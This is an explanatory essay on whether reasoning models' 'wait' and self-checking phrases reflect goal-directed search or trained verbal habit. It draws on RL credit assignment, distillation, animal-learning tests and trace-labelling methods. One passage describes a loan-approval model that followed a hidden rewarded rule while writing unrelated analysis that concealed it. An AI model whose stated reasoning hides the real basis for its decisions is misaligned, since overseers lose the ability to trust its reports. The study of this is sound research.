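# How to tell goal-directed search from learned verbal habit in a model's chain of thought

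## Reasoning models and the phrases that look like deliberation

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its working at length before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made these models well known, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all sell them. Much of the working reads like someone thinking aloud. The model writes "wait" or "hmm, let me check that", or gives up on one method and announces another. These passages might come from a process that is searching for the answer, or they might be verbal habits that training has made common, and you usually can't tell which by reading them.

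### Tokens, policies and chains of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop is the whole writing process, whether the text is a recipe or a proof.

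Researchers call the trained model a policy when they look at it this way, as a rule that gives the probability of each next token given the text so far. If q is the question and o₁, o₂ and so on are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output o is a product:

$$\pi(o \mid q) = \prod_t \pi(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

A stock phrase like "wait" matters because every token a model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. Writing out the working helps only because later tokens can then depend on the intermediate results. In the same way, writing "wait" makes an objection more likely to come next.

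The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. A trace is one complete chain of thought from an attempt at a problem. Because the software draws tokens at random, a model given the same problem twice will usually produce two different traces.

### Where the models learn to write like this

A base model has been pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Its training text still includes many examples of people working through problems and correcting themselves. Some developers now add a late phase called mid-training, which uses selected data that can include traces written by reasoning models.

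Outcome-based reinforcement learning starts from a model's own attempts and rewards only the final answer. The standard example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and trained directly from a base model. For each question the policy writes 16 traces, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. (A further reward, for putting the reasoning between the right tags, makes no difference to the point.) Each trace i then gets a score relative to its group, called its advantage:

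$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 traces are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right trace has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right traces and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

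Training on outcomes gives every part of a trace the same reward, so it reinforces the line that solved the problem as much as the dead end before it and the "wait" in between. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, argues from this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that rewarding outcomes gives no reason to believe the system learned anything about process. That seems a bit too strong. Over very many traces, training lowers the probability of a word that makes no difference to success about as much as it raises it, so the method does favour what helps. But the averaging is rough, and training can reinforce a phrase merely because useful text tends to follow it.

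Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already appears in some successful traces, so its results depend on the starting model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small base models identically on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen's text had contained checks and backtracking from the start, while Llama's had contained hardly any. Fine-tuning Llama on traces full of such passages before reinforcement learning let it catch up, even when every trace ended in a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on traces padded with placeholder tokens did not help. A model can therefore learn the manner of checking from traces that all failed, and reward can then make it useful.

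A distilled model instead learns to imitate another model's traces. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces filtered for correct answers, and trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to reproduce them token by token. This training teaches the smaller models to predict "wait" where the original model wrote it, and includes no reward for solving problems.

These differences show up in simple word counts. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted "wait" in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints. The table lists five of them, with their scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

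| Model | Kind | MATH-500 | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | base | 10.8% | 0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | outcome-based reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distilled, on Qwen2.5-32B | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | base | 52.3% | 5.07 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | outcome-based reinforcement learning on OLMo-3 7B | 84.9% | 12.68 |

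Two models built on the same Qwen base both reach about 90% accuracy, but one writes "wait" several times a page and the other wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. The base model's own score is low partly because of the prompt format. The pattern is general. In 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from bases lacking the word, it remained almost absent, while accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. When developers instead fine-tuned such bases on reasoning traces, 13 of the 14 resulting models began using "wait". OLMo-3, whose developers published every stage of training, began using it during mid-training, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate.

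The models in these comparisons also differ in other ways, and Kou and colleagues point out that a model can reconsider a step without writing "wait". Still, the comparisons rule out the simple explanation that rewarding right answers produces the word because it is necessary for reasoning.

### An example trace

The mathematical samples in DeepSeek's training set average about 6,100 tokens. The trace below is invented and much shorter, but its parts are typical. The problem is to find every real number x for which √(x + 6) = x.

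> 1. First I need to get rid of the square root.
> 2. Splitting it up gives √x + √6 = x.
> 3. Wait, the root of a sum isn't the sum of the roots. That won't work, so back to the original equation.
> 4. Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x², so (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, and x is 3 or −2.
> 5. Let me check both. For 3, √9 = 3, which is fine. For −2, √4 = 2, and that isn't −2, so drop it.
> 6. So x = 3. Wait, let me double-check: √(3 + 6) = √9 = 3. Yes.

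Line 1 states a subgoal, an intermediate thing to achieve on the way to the answer. Line 3 opens with a reflection token, a word that often begins a passage of reconsideration. Researchers draw up their own lists of these tokens. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) lists thirteen words and phrases, including "hmm", "alternatively" and "hold on", as well as the ordinary words "but" and "check". The rest of line 3 is a backtrack, which abandons the approach of line 2 and returns to an earlier point. Line 4 contains a candidate answer, "3 or −2". Line 5 is a check, which Gandhi and colleagues call verification. It is corrective because it fixes the wrong candidate answer. Line 6 is a confirmatory check. It repeats a sum from line 5 and changes nothing.

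The word "wait" appears twice and serves a rather different purpose each time. *Oops, Wait* (2026) draws much the same distinction among real occurrences, sorting them by whether they come before or after the model's probability for the answer jumps. The earlier ones tend to turn the reasoning in a new direction, while the later ones mostly introduce double-checking or restatement.

### Two explanations of the same words

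One account of the trace is goal-directed search, in which the model produces and tests steps because of their expected effect on reaching the goal. On that account, the model drops −2 in line 5 because the goal is a number that satisfies the original equation, and −2 doesn't.

The other account is verbal habit, in which the preceding text triggers a phrase or routine whether or not it helps. On this account, "let me check both" very often followed a squared equation with two roots in the traces that earned reward or that the model learned to copy, so the model learned to continue with that phrase.

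Search and habit are hard to separate because a habit can also lead to the right answer. The words "let me check both" make a substitution likely to come next, the substitution gives √4 = 2, and the model rejects the wrong root. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* found that reflection tokens become more frequent with problem complexity in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and in Qwen3-Thinking, but this doesn't help much to tell the two apart. Search would produce that pattern, and so would a habit if long, tangled algebra contains more of the cues that trigger it.

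A language model only predicts the next token whether its chain of thought reflects goal-directed search or learned verbal habit, so that fact can't settle which one is happening. The two accounts differ on what the probabilities depend on, and in particular on whether they would change if the goal changed and the surrounding text did not. Line 6 looks more like habit than line 5 does because the same sum appears one line above it, but people also double-check sums they have just done.

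### What people read into the phrases

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1-Zero includes a famous passage in which the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The company presented this "aha moment", and a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" during training, as a clear sign of "self-evolution".

Reading these phrases as deliberation easily leads to reading them as signs of agency. The same report takes R1-Zero's development as a sign that reinforcement learning could lead to "more autonomous and adaptive models". If the backtracking and checking are goal-directed search, then training on outcomes alone has produced a model that pursues an end and changes its means when they fail. That would matter a lot for predicting what such models do when given more freedom to act. If the phrases are habits, the transcripts give much weaker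 grounds for worry or hope about autonomous models.

DeepSeek is more guarded in its appendix than in its main text. For R1, the product that followed R1-Zero, human annotators rewrote sample traces in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more of them to match, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 writes "I". In the appendix, DeepSeek concedes that this style may win "unwarranted trust", and says the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared distilled R1 models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones and interpreted the distilled models' preference for "I" over "we" as suggesting "greater self-awareness". More likely, the distilled models had inherited R1's style.

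Readers also take the phrases as signs of competence, since a solver who stops to check seems more trustworthy. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a common belief that reasoning models detect their own errors and adjust their reasoning. The evidence for this is mixed at best. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) compared R1-Zero's responses with and without self-reflection on the same questions, with eight attempts at each. In nearly half the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

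OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens at the output rate, and in a sample usage record from its *Reasoning models* guide they make up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, about 86%. Customers can buy more reasoning by choosing a higher effort setting, up to "xhigh". Anthropic also charges for the full thinking, not the shorter summary that customers receive, according to its *extended thinking* documentation. Kang and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and found that the text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. Some customers will want that gain, but most of the text after the first answer resembles line 6 of the example more than line 5.

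### Which models anyone can study

Customers often can't read the reasoning traces they pay for. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning tokens and offers an optional summary. Anthropic tells developers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought", and on many of its models even the summary is off by default. Google also returns summaries. A summary is nearly useless for telling search from verbal habit, because summarising changes the wording that needs to be examined. It may drop a "wait" that was in the original, or replace a page of confused reasoning with "I verified the result".

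Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from open models such as DeepSeek's, Qwen and OLMo, where researchers can read whole traces, count words, and edit the text halfway through before letting the model continue. Many of these models are small. The reinforcement learning runs that Kou and colleagues examined used only English mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Only the developers of the largest closed models can check whether those models acquired their phrases in the same way.

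## What search and habit each predict

Animal psychologists faced much the same problem long before language models existed. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. The presses look the same either way. Psychologists such as Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine therefore defined goal-directed action by what would make it change, and their definition applies fairly well to text.

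### The rat and the lever

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for goal-directed action. The action must reflect knowledge of what it causes, and the animal must want that outcome when it acts. A habit meets neither criterion, because past reward has tied the response to a situation that now triggers it regardless of the outcome.

Outcome devaluation is the test of whether the animal acts because it wants the outcome now. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the standard version:

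1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat some pellets and an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. The rat comes to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and the same injections on separate days, so it forms no such aversion.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

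A rat that pressed to get pellets now presses less than the controls do, while a rat that pressed out of habit keeps pressing even though it would refuse a pellet.

The lever delivers nothing in step 3 because, if it still produced the sickening pellets, every press would punish the rat and even a habitual rat would soon stop. Without any food, the rat can only cut back by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. The test also works when an outcome becomes more valuable. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press for either water or a salt solution. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more, even though the lever again delivered nothing.

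Contingency degradation breaks the connection between the lever and the pellet without making the pellet less attractive. Once the rat has learned to press, the experimenter makes pellets equally available whether it presses or not. A goal-directed rat then presses less, because pressing gains it nothing, while a habitual rat keeps pressing. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed only if it responds both to this change and to a change in the pellet's value.

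Both tests can be adapted to the invented trace in the previous section, where the model solves √(x + 6) = x by squaring, gets 3 and −2, and checks both. For devaluation, the experimenter keeps the equation but asks only for the roots of the squared version. Now −2 belongs in the answer, and checking it against the original equation serves no purpose. For contingency degradation, the experimenter keeps the original request but tells the model that a program will test every root it writes down and delete the false ones. The user still wants the right answer, but the model's own check no longer affects whether they get it. A model that checks in order to reach the goal should drop the check in both cases. The tests resemble the rat's session without food because the model's weights aren't updated during them.

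The rat learns that the pellets are bad while it is away from the lever, but a model usually learns about a new goal from the same text that might trigger its habits. If it checks less after reading "a rough answer is fine", it may only have learned that this phrase tends to precede text with less checking. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) raises a similar worry about experiments that make chatbots "anxious" by showing them stories of trauma. The training text already describes how frightened people fill in questionnaires, so a model can produce the expected scores just by continuing that pattern. When Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to forecast the result of one such experiment, all three predicted both the rise in anxiety after the stories and the fall after a relaxation text. A changed goal is therefore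 better evidence when the training text is unlikely to have paired it with less checking.

These tests also don't show how an animal or a model works out what to do. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that behaviour can provide evidence that an agent uses predictions about consequences, but finding out how it computes them means looking inside. Rats sometimes hesitate at a fork in a maze and look back and forth, which is a little like a model's "wait". Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error. The rats that do it most are better learners, and they do it less with practice. Dolan and Dayan still count it only as indirect evidence of search. The case became stronger when researchers found that place cells, brain cells that represent locations, become active at choice points in a way that is consistent with a rat exploring its options in advance.

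### When the devaluation is at fault

Failing one of these tests doesn't prove habit. Balleine and Dezfouli object that researchers who call an action habitual usually rely on a null result, the absence of a difference from the control group. An animal would give the same result if it were confused or forgetful, or if it failed to connect what it knows about the lever with its dislike of the pellets.

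The experimenter can also fail to change what the subject wants. In several earlier studies, people learned to press keys for snacks and then ate their fill of one of the snacks. Many kept pressing for it, and two research teams concluded that a single day of training had given them a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later or thought that collecting more rewards counted as doing well.

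Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore ran a version with money. Their 107 students spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn diamonds and gold bars of equal value. A message then told them that gold would now cost them money, and they were tested with no rewards on offer. This time 71 of the students (66%) clearly cut back on gold, and most of the other 36 cut back a little. Longer training did not make the students' behavior more habitual. If anything, it made it less so, since 40 of the 52 students with three days of practice clearly cut back, against 31 of the 55 with one day.

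The less the announcement made students prefer diamonds to gold, the less they tended to change their pressing. The rank correlation was 0.32, and the equivalent figures in two of the snack studies were 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest and come from unplanned analyses, so weak devaluation probably doesn't explain everyone who kept pressing. They do mean that some people who seemed to be pressing out of habit were pursuing something they still wanted.

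The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Suppose the prompt asks for the roots of the squared equation and the model still checks −2 against the original. If its final answer is "3 and −2", it adopted the new goal but checked anyway, which looks like habit. If its final answer is "3", it was still solving the original equation, so the test can't show whether the check is a habit. The experimenter therefore needs evidence that the goal changed, separate from the behaviour being tested. Lack of ability can also mislead, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns of this problem in attempts to measure goal-directedness.

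### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known story about mindless checking concerns the Sphex, a digger wasp, and it is an obvious comparison for a model that double-checks a sum it did one line earlier. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to the threshold of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge reported in 1963 that this once happened forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly from 1973 onwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but runs mechanically.

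The wasps often don't behave like this. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested another colony, whose wasps stopped inspecting after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. In America, George and Elizabeth Peckham found a wasp that did so the fifth time she recovered her prey. A popular science book that Wooldridge cited describes the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out, and the cognitive scientists who took the story from him seem not to have looked further.

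In the most careful test in Keijzer's survey, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey up to fifteen times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repeated visit may also be useful. Some species use it to turn round so they can grab the prey and pull it in, and Brockmann thought it was almost certainly a response to the risk of prey getting stuck in the entrance.

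Twelve wasps out of 31 is still a lot, so the story seems exaggerated rather than false. A single trace in which a model writes "wait" nine times in a row is about as informative as Fabre's one wasp. Readers need many traces to know whether the loop is typical, and they need to consider what the repetition might be doing. Keijzer also suggests that people love the story because the wasp suddenly seems to turn from an agent into a machine. Readers of chains of thought can react the same way to a loop, and the opposite way when a model appears to have an insight.

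### How training could reward an idle phrase

A wasp's routine evolved, and evolution tends to remove useless habits because they reduce an animal's chances of reproducing. It is less clear that training would remove a useless phrase from a model, because filler gets the same credit as everything else in a trace. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that credit is shared equally in this way under the method behind R1-Zero.

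Take a group of 8 attempts at one question, of which 5 are correct. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. The advantages are then:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx +0.77 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx -1.29$$

Now suppose that "let me double-check" appears in 4 of the correct traces and 1 of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of the traces that contain it gives the overall push on the phrase:

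$$4 \times 0.77 - 1.29 \approx +1.8$$

Training therefore makes the phrase more likely, though the size of the real update also depends on other things, such as the length of each trace. The sum doesn't show whether the double-checking caught an error or did anything at all. The three traces without the phrase add up to −1.8, so whatever the model wrote in its place becomes less likely.

The +1.8 arose by chance, so it doesn't show that a model would fill up with idle phrases. If the phrase has nothing to do with success, it appears in a random 5 of the 8 traces, and there are 56 possible sets of 5.

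| Correct traces with the phrase | Wrong traces with the phrase | Ways it can happen | Push on the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | +3.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | +1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | −2.3 |

The pushes average exactly zero when weighted by how often each case comes up, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and a random selection from the group therefore averages zero. An idle phrase can keep becoming more common over many groups only through a correlation with success or a run of luck.

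The correlation has to arise among attempts at the same question, so training won't strengthen a phrase just because it appears often on easy questions. But a phrase can still correlate with success without contributing to it. An attempt that has reached an answer has an obvious place to write "let me double-check", while one that is stuck in the algebra may never get that far. Correct traces will then contain the phrase more often, and training will strengthen it even if the double-checking never changes an answer.

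Chance matters less as the number of groups grows. In this example, the push from one group has a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the phrase stayed equally common, chance would typically move the total push up or down by about 15 over 100 groups and about 150 over 10,000. A correlation that added 0.3 per group would contribute 30 over 100 groups and 3,000 over 10,000. The noise is still considerable, and *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point more generally: for tokens with little influence on the result, most of the training signal comes from what the other tokens did. If a phrase drifts into all 8 traces, its total push is zero in every group, so the reward does nothing to remove it.

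OpenAI's o3 may be an example of drift. It has written strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* compares this to the way languages drift, on the grounds that repeating a word is hardly an efficient shorthand, but this is a guess based on how the text looks.

The average of zero holds only for the simplest form of the algorithm. In practice, developers also use clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, often to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can then move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, but no probability can exceed 1, so clipping doesn't limit its increase. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that clipping therefore favours what the model was already likely to write, which would help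 an existing habit spread.

A model can change a lot during training on rewards that contain no information about success, although researchers dispute the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments with random rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 problems after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping amplified the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in code, though other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal. Another is that the model had seen the test before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their first 60%.

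Training doesn't have to give every part of a trace equal credit. *Know When to Stop* (2026) lists several methods that vary the credit using learned weights, an external judge or estimates of how promising the trace looks partway through. A model trained with one of these methods could well produce less idle text.

### Leftovers from training

Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) proposes that much of what reasoning models write is left over from training. The text was once correlated with reward, and the model still produces it although it no longer serves a function. Biddulph calls such text vestigial, after organs that lost their function during evolution.

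The main evidence comes from a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model learned the rule but often didn't mention it, and wrote ordinary-sounding analysis of the applicant instead. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. When it had to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% if the system prompt no longer asked for reasoning.

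Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. This may be right, but the drop is sizable. If half of the applications called for approval, guessing would score 50%, and the model lost about a third to a half of its advantage over guessing. The experiment can't show whether the unfamiliar format confused the model or the written analysis had been contributing to its decisions.

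A second result from the same project supports the point about correlation more directly. Mentioning income tended to lead the untrained model to the right decision when the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, and to the wrong decision when the rule was to approve those with a negative one. Across many such rules, training generally made the model mention the relevant fact more often if doing so had gone with correct decisions at the start, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. So under the negative-income rule, the model learned to write about other things, such as the applicant's master's degree. Early in training, this text probably helps the model, although Biddulph says it doesn't, because it replaces a sentence that would have led to the wrong decision. Once the model has learned the rule, the text may no longer be useful, but it will remain unless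 the developer also penalises length.

### Three hypotheses and five tests

All this leaves three hypotheses about a passage such as "let me check both": search, and two kinds of verbal habit.

Under search, the check should change or disappear if the goal changes or checking stops being of any use.

A cue-triggered routine is a habit with cues so well tuned by training that the model usually checks where checking helps, and then actually carries out the check. The Sphex wasp's inspection of its burrow is roughly like this, at least in the wasps that keep repeating it. Another example is checking both roots whenever a squared equation produces two.

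If a phrase such as "wait" is only a verbal habit, the text that follows it does not help the model reach its goal. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from Kambhampati's lab in which replacing a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. In earlier work at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. These results suggest that the content of a chain of thought does not always contribute to performance, though neither result was about the use of "wait" in a model such as R1.

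Many observations fit more than one of these hypotheses. Schulz and Scheuber describe an example from experiments in which dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with some control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment, so for decades no one could choose between them. Researchers finally distinguished them by silencing the brain region through which, on the second theory, control suppresses passivity. Rats that had been able to end their shocks then became as passive as rats that never could, as only the second theory predicted.

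The table gives the predictions for the five tests in the coming sections. A check's hit rate is the share of wrong answers it leads the model to revise, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it leads the model to revise.

| Test | Search | Cue-triggered routine | Bare verbal habit | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or add the words | Losing the check costs accuracy; an added "wait" has little effect if nothing needs checking | Losing the check costs accuracy; an added "wait" sets off a check, needed or not | Accuracy stays the same | Mainly bare habit from the other two |
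| Change the goal, keep the problem | The check changes to suit the new goal | The check stays | The phrase stays | Search from the other two |
| Insert an obstacle | The model finds a way round, even if the obstacle is unfamiliar | The model recovers only from familiar kinds of obstacle | The model may write "wait" but carries on as before | All three, if the obstacle is unfamiliar; otherwise only bare habit from the other two |
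| Score the checks as error detectors | Hit rate well above false-alarm rate | The same, at least for familiar errors | The two rates are about equal | Bare habit from the other two |
| Look where checking cannot help | The check disappears | The check appears if its cues do | The phrase appears if its cues do | Search from the other two |

Most of the tests rule out only one of the three explanations (search, cue-triggered routine and bare habit), so one test is rarely enough. If a model's checks catch many errors, it could be searching or following a cue-triggered routine. If it keeps checking after the goal has changed, it could be following a cue-triggered routine or repeating a phrase out of bare habit. If its checks catch many errors and it also keeps checking after the goal has changed, it is following a cue-triggered routine, because neither search nor bare habit predicts both results.

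Testing these predictions also takes some care. Experiments with filler dots at New York University show that meaningless text can help, probably because every extra token gives the model another round of computation. Deleting a passage could therefore lower accuracy even if its words were idle, so a fair comparison would replace the passage with filler of the same length. Testing whether a model still checks its work where checking can't help is fair only if the model can tell that it can't help. Even then, a model that isn't penalized for extra tokens has little reason to stop, so a few pointless checks are only weak evidence against search.

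Search is hardest to distinguish from a very good routine. With enough well-tuned cues, a routine would do whatever search does in every situation that resembles training, and the two would behave differently only in unfamiliar situations. One could argue that they are then not deeply different, and that search is just what people call a routine that generalises widely. Dolan and Dayan describe goal-directed and habitual control as the two ends of what is probably a spectrum. A model's position on that spectrum still matters for predicting what it will do with a goal it has never had before.

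### One behaviour in one setting

Whether a rat acts from habit or toward a goal depends on the situation. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever is available throughout a long session. In another experiment, presses were rewarded only during a 30-second tone, and the rats were still goal-directed after more than 1,000 rewarded presses. Predictability seems to explain part of the difference. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half of the tones did. (When the cue was the insertion of the lever itself, habits formed either way.) Habits also weaken when the rat moves to a different box, and an unexpected reward can make the behaviour goal-directed again.

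Verdicts about language models should be just as narrow. In the example trace, checking −2 might turn out to be search and the second check of 3 a habit, even though the same model wrote both within a few lines. A check that is habitual on textbook equations might be search on a puzzle the model has rarely seen, or might never appear there. If the finding about predictability carries over from rats, and it may not, habits will be strongest on the kinds of problem where the same check helped every time in training. To be usable, a verdict must therefore specify the model, the type of problem, the prompt and the behaviour, for instance that on equations with a square root this model checks both roots whether or not the user needs it to.

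## How to find and label the behaviour in a trace

Before testing whether a model's checking is search or habit, we need to decide which passages count as checking. Looking for words like "wait" can pick up passages where the model reconsiders nothing and miss passages where it does reconsider. The invented trace below contains an example of each. The problem asks for the larger root of x² − 5x − 14 = 0.

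> 1. Complete the square: half of 5 is 5/2, so (x − 5/2)² = 14 + 25/4.
> 2. These fractions are ugly. −7 and 2 multiply to −14 and add to −5, so (x − 7)(x + 2) = 0.
> 3. The roots are 7 and −2, so the larger one is 7.
> 4. Wait, is that right? 49 − 35 − 14 = 0. Yes.
> 5. The answer is 7.

Line 2 switches solution methods without a marker word, while line 4 opens with "wait" but changes nothing. The equation comes from the instructions for human raters in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Those instructions count a switch from completing the square to factoring as a change in thinking. The table shows how four common methods would treat the two lines.

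| Method | Line 2: new method, no marker | Line 4: "wait", no change |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Misses it | Counts it |
| Language model as judge, looking for a marker and a real revision | Rejects it, as it has no marker | Rejects it, as it revises nothing |
| Extraction of candidate answers | Misses it, as no answer has appeared yet | Counts it as confirmatory |
| Resampling | Scores it near zero if the model would have reached 7 anyway | Scores it near zero |

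In this trace, a word-list search would find one instance, and a human rater looking for changes of method would find a different one.

### Word lists

A word list is quick to apply and gives the same result every time, which suited Kou and colleagues' comparison of many models. But the count misleads when people treat it as the number of times a model reconsidered. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) give a real example similar to line 4 in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They inserted a correct step written by another model into the reasoning of a distilled Qwen model, which wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on.

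Longer lists of phrases catch more changes of direction, but also more ordinary prose. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's list has thirteen families of phrases, including "instead", "turns out" and "cannot be". A model may write "x cannot be negative" in the middle of algebra that doesn't change direction, so they use the list only as a first filter.

To check whether the phrase filter misses any shifts, human readers examined 100 responses that contained none of its phrases and found no real shifts. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% in such responses. The full procedure finds shifts in only 2.65% of the same small Qwen model's mathematics traces, so the filter could be missing as many shifts as the procedure finds.

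### A language model as judge

OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges the traces that pass the filter. It must answer yes only if a trace contains both an explicit cue and a material revision, such as rejecting an earlier idea, picking a new candidate answer or switching method. If its verdict is uncertain or malformed, the software records "no shift".

This removes cases like line 4, which a word list can't do, but it also excludes line 2 by design. The instructions also include the line "Be conservative; these events are rare." This is odd because the judge's verdicts are used to measure how rare the events are.

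Von Recum and colleagues use a Qwen model to label sentences without relying on marker words. The model reads one sentence at a time and answers yes or no to whether it indicates that the earlier reasoning contains an error or something irrelevant. It makes mistakes, perhaps because it sees so little context. When the researchers clustered the sentences labelled "doubtful", two of the ten largest clusters consisted of plain mathematics, such as "If m = n, then gcd(m, n) = m."

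### What kappa does and doesn't measure

Both teams compared their judges with people and reported the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. If two raters agree on a share p₀ of the items, and would agree on a share pₑ by chance given how often each says yes, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The doubt classifier matched the majority of four human raters on 93.7% of 400 sentences. About half the sentences expressed doubt, so chance agreement was about 50%, and kappa was (0.937 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.87.

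Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the event is rare. Two judges that each label 2.5% of traces as shifts will agree about 95% of the time by chance, because both label nearly every trace as having no shift. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reworded the judge's instructions in five ways, the versions agreed on 98.3% of the labels for the untrained model, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.66.

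The shift judge agreed with the human majority on 18 of 20 traces, for a kappa of 0.79. With so few traces, one more disagreement would have cut kappa to about 0.69. The human raters agreed with each other much less, with an average kappa of 0.42, so there may not be a settled idea of a "change in thinking" for the judge to match. The raters were also told to count only a change of method, while the judge could count a corrected hypothesis or a new candidate answer as well.

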